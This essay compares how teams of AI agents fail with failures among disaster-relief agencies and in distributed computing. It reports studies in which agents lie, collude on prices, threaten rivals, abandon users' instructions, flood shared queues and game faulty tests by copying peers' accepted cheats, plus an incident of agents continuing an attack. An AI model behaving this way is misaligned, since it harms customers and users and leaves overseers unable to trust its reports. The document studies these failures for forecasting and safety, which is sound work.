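Retraining can change AI agents' behaviour much faster than any reform has changed that of relief agencies. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated contest between businesses. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

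But whoever retrains an agent also chooses whose interests it serves. A developer that sells agents to competing firms has a commercial reason to train each one to favour its own user. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train agents for teamwork instead of relying on clever prompts. Developers can do this most easily by training their own agents together, but the habits those agents learn may not carry over to working with unfamiliar agents. Training for teamwork also has risks. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a lead agent helped make them too ready to defer to other agents.

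Logs help less when several organisations are involved, because each can read only its own. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents reason in readable language mainly because developers trained them on human text, and that further training for performance could make their reasoning less readable. They add that dismissal and legal liability, which restrain employees, don't deter an agent.

These differences affect the four forecasts in different ways.

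The forecast that work will be duplicated is stronger for AI agents, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Messages that take little effort help only if agents see which tasks others have claimed before they act, and not every message is worth sending. Anthropic observes that passing on context takes an agent about as much effort as acting on it. Suppose a task takes 1 unit of effort and telling the other agents about it takes c. If the chance that another agent would otherwise repeat the task is q, the message saves q units on average, so it is worth sending only when q is greater than c. When c is near 1, the message is almost never worth sending. Agents may therefore duplicate more work than agencies do but waste less each time, unless a person has to deal with the results.

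The prediction that agents will withhold information is weaker when they share a goal, because effort and career worries no longer discourage sharing, but it still applies when their principals compete. Studying relief agencies also gives little warning of the opposite failure, in which agents share information they shouldn't. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they didn't, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. This helped the sellers at their customers' expense.

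The prediction that coordination will take a lot of time and effort is also weaker for AI agents, since they don't sit in meetings and teams of a thousand have finished large projects. But congestion can still slow them down. When Anthropic's agents had to share a job queue and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

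The forecast about mandate conflict becomes stronger for AI agents, because they can lock each other out of a computer within minutes, while two relief agencies can argue for months about who leads. Agents can also end a conflict by abandoning their instructions. In several runs of Anthropic's test with conflicting programming languages, the three agents held a performance contest, and the two losers gave up the language their users had asked for.

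### Cheating that spreads between agents

Relief evaluations gave no reason to expect that AI agents would copy one another's cheating as fast as they do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, the sample size and a range for each predicted result.

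Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Under the rules, agents could not write code to get round a test, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that deliberately produced the wrong answer.

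When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

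Teams that had already produced a cheat may have had problems on which cheating was easy, which could explain some of that gap. Another experiment avoided this by planting accepted cheats in the record. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

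When agents copy each other, a low individual rate of cheating can still lead to widespread cheating. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, a team without copying will have about one cheat on average. But the chance that at least one agent cheats is 1 − 0.93^16, or 69%, so if nearly all the others copy the first cheat they see, nearly every agent will cheat in most teams.

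Catching the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may act as permission, and that the record also shows a method that works, which matters when every honest solution fails.

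The timing of warnings mattered. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if it already showed the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Even without "accepted" labels, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

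Cheating spread more readily than it persisted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Among new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so an honest agent could not pass. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A team of agents from different developers might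 include some that don't copy cheats, but the experiments didn't test mixed teams.

The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a similar case outside such experiments, a security incident in which agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue an attack. It cautions that agents probably found the others' message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly they influenced one another.

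Relief agencies share bad habits too. The tsunami evaluators found some evidence, for example, that international agencies hired staff away from local NGOs. But AI agents can copy each other's shortcuts more easily, because an AI agent only has to read a file, while a relief agency needs money, staff and usually a manager's approval.

### What is known about forecasting by analogy

Analogies can improve forecasts, but forecasts made without them have low accuracy. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts to predict the outcomes of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. The experts chose from three to six possible outcomes for each conflict. Green and Armstrong disguised the conflicts where necessary and discarded answers from experts who recognised a conflict.

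One group used its unaided judgement. The other followed a set procedure:

1. Each expert described as many similar past cases as possible.
2. The expert listed how each case resembled the new conflict and how it differed, and rated the similarity from 0 to 10.
3. The expert matched the outcome of each past case to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict.
4. The researchers took the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast, under a rule they had fixed beforehand.

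Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, and experts using structured analogies 46%. Among those using analogies, experts who could think of only one case were right 38% of the time, and those who could think of two or more were right 56% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% when the expert also had direct experience of the closest case, though this figure is based on only 23 forecasts.

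The fixed rule was useful because experts didn't always follow their own evidence. In 22 cases they made a prediction that contradicted the analogies they had just listed. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

The averages cover eight conflicts in which accuracy varied widely. Structured analogies were right 92% of the time about the dam and 8% about the takeover. Green and Armstrong also didn't assign experts to the two methods at random or control how many similar cases each could think of, and experts who thought of several may simply know more. Combining all of an expert's cases gave worse forecasts (39% to 40%) than using the closest one, so having several cases may help because one of them is a better match.

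Confidence is a poor substitute for this kind of procedure. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that experts' high-confidence forecasts of conflicts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41%. It also reports that role play, in which people act out the conflict, reduced error by 47% in an earlier study. With AI agents, researchers can improve on role play by running the agents themselves.

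All this research concerned decisions by people. Predicting the behaviour of software from that of organisations requires a larger extrapolation, so these percentages can't be taken as the accuracy of such a forecast.

Predicting from a single analogy is risky, even when the two cases look similar. Green and Armstrong describe how American officials approved an oil refinery in Maine based on one comparison, with the Welsh port of Milford Haven, which had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

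### Distributed computing as a second comparison

The obvious second case to compare with AI agents is distributed computing, the study of how multiple computers work together on one job. Mieczkowski and colleagues list four properties it shares with teams of agents. Each member has only local information, members communicate by sending messages, they work at the same time, and any of them can fail.

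| Failure | What relief agencies suggest | What distributed computing suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Responders crowd the most visible sites | Members that act on out-of-date information overwrite one another's work |
| Withholding | Rivalry, confidentiality, effort and ignorance all cause it | A missing message is a fault to work around, whatever the motive |
| Coordination cost | Meetings multiply and small agencies stop attending | Formulas limit the gain from extra members and count the links between them |
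| Mandate conflict | Agencies dispute who is entitled to lead | Rules can decide who uses a resource first, but not who deserves it |

Distributed computing is a better guide than relief agencies to duplication and coordination overhead among AI agents. It is quantitative, and its remedies, such as locks, are software that agents can use directly. Its predictions about speed, conflicting edits and slow members were also fairly accurate in Mieczkowski and colleagues' own experiments.

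Relief agencies are a better guide than distributed computing to withholding and mandate conflict, because its usual models assume that a working computer follows the common procedure rather than bargaining for its owner. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge other mismatches between distributed computing and AI agents. Agents write in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, and an agent that has failed may produce a plausible wrong answer instead of stopping.

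Distributed computing does have a theory of groups in which some members send false information. In a classic result, a group with f such members can be sure of reaching agreement only if it has at least 3f + 1 members, unless messages carry signatures that nobody can forge. A group of 16 can therefore tolerate five. But this protection holds only while the number of bad members stays within the limit, and in Vaid's teams one accepted cheat could lead nearly everyone who saw it to cheat too.

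Nobody would have expected that from either comparison. Vaid used a third, psychological research on how individual people follow what their group does and approves of, and correctly predicted that an "accepted" label would increase copying. This is a good reason not to rely on relief agencies alone.

### Selection and hindsight

Forecasts drawn from relief work are weakened because evaluations focus on conspicuous failures and depend heavily on interviews. The tsunami response was in fact effective at meeting immediate survival needs, according to the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition. Six months after the disaster, about 500,000 people in Aceh had a solid roof, most of them in other families' homes, while 70,000 were still in tents.

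Failures can look much more common than they are if evaluators write them up more often than other operations. Suppose 5% of joint operations go badly, and evaluators write up 80% of those but only 10% of the rest. Failures would then make up about 30% of write-ups, about six times their true share.

The evidence on AI agents has a similar bias. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly record dramatic incidents, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's live database. If observers in both fields notice the same kinds of failure, the two records will look more alike than the behaviour they describe.

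Interviews can also mislead about causes. Many agencies told the tsunami evaluators that the media and their own donors were pressing them for quick, visible results. The evaluators concluded that this pressure was more perceived than real. Whether AI agents will fail in the same way depends on why the agencies failed, so a mistaken explanation from 2005 can lead to wrong predictions about AI agents.

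The second weakness is hindsight. The Linux developers' complaints about duplicate reports, the free-sharing game and the experiments on coding teams were all public before the forecasts they seem to confirm. Anyone who knows these results can choose, even unintentionally, the parts of the relief record that fit them. The comparison can therefore explain the existing evidence, but that is easier than predicting it.

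People forecasting the next round of experiments should start with several comparison cases, list how each differs from the new situation, and choose the closest case for each type of failure before seeing any results. They should also say which results would prove their forecasts wrong. The forecast "Agents will sometimes duplicate work" is useless because almost any result would fit it.

A better forecast would describe a test in which ten agents from at least three developers each choose one of 50 equally valuable tasks without seeing the others' choices. Every agent beyond the first on a task would count as surplus. If the agents chose at random, an average of 0.85 would be surplus. A forecaster might give an 80% chance that the average over many runs will be at least three surplus agents. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, that forecast would score 0.04 if right and 0.64 if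 wrong, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

One such test for each of the four failures would be too few, because someone tossing a coin would get at least three of the four right 31% of the time. With 20 forecasts on separate questions, the chance of getting at least 15 right by tossing a coin falls to 2%.
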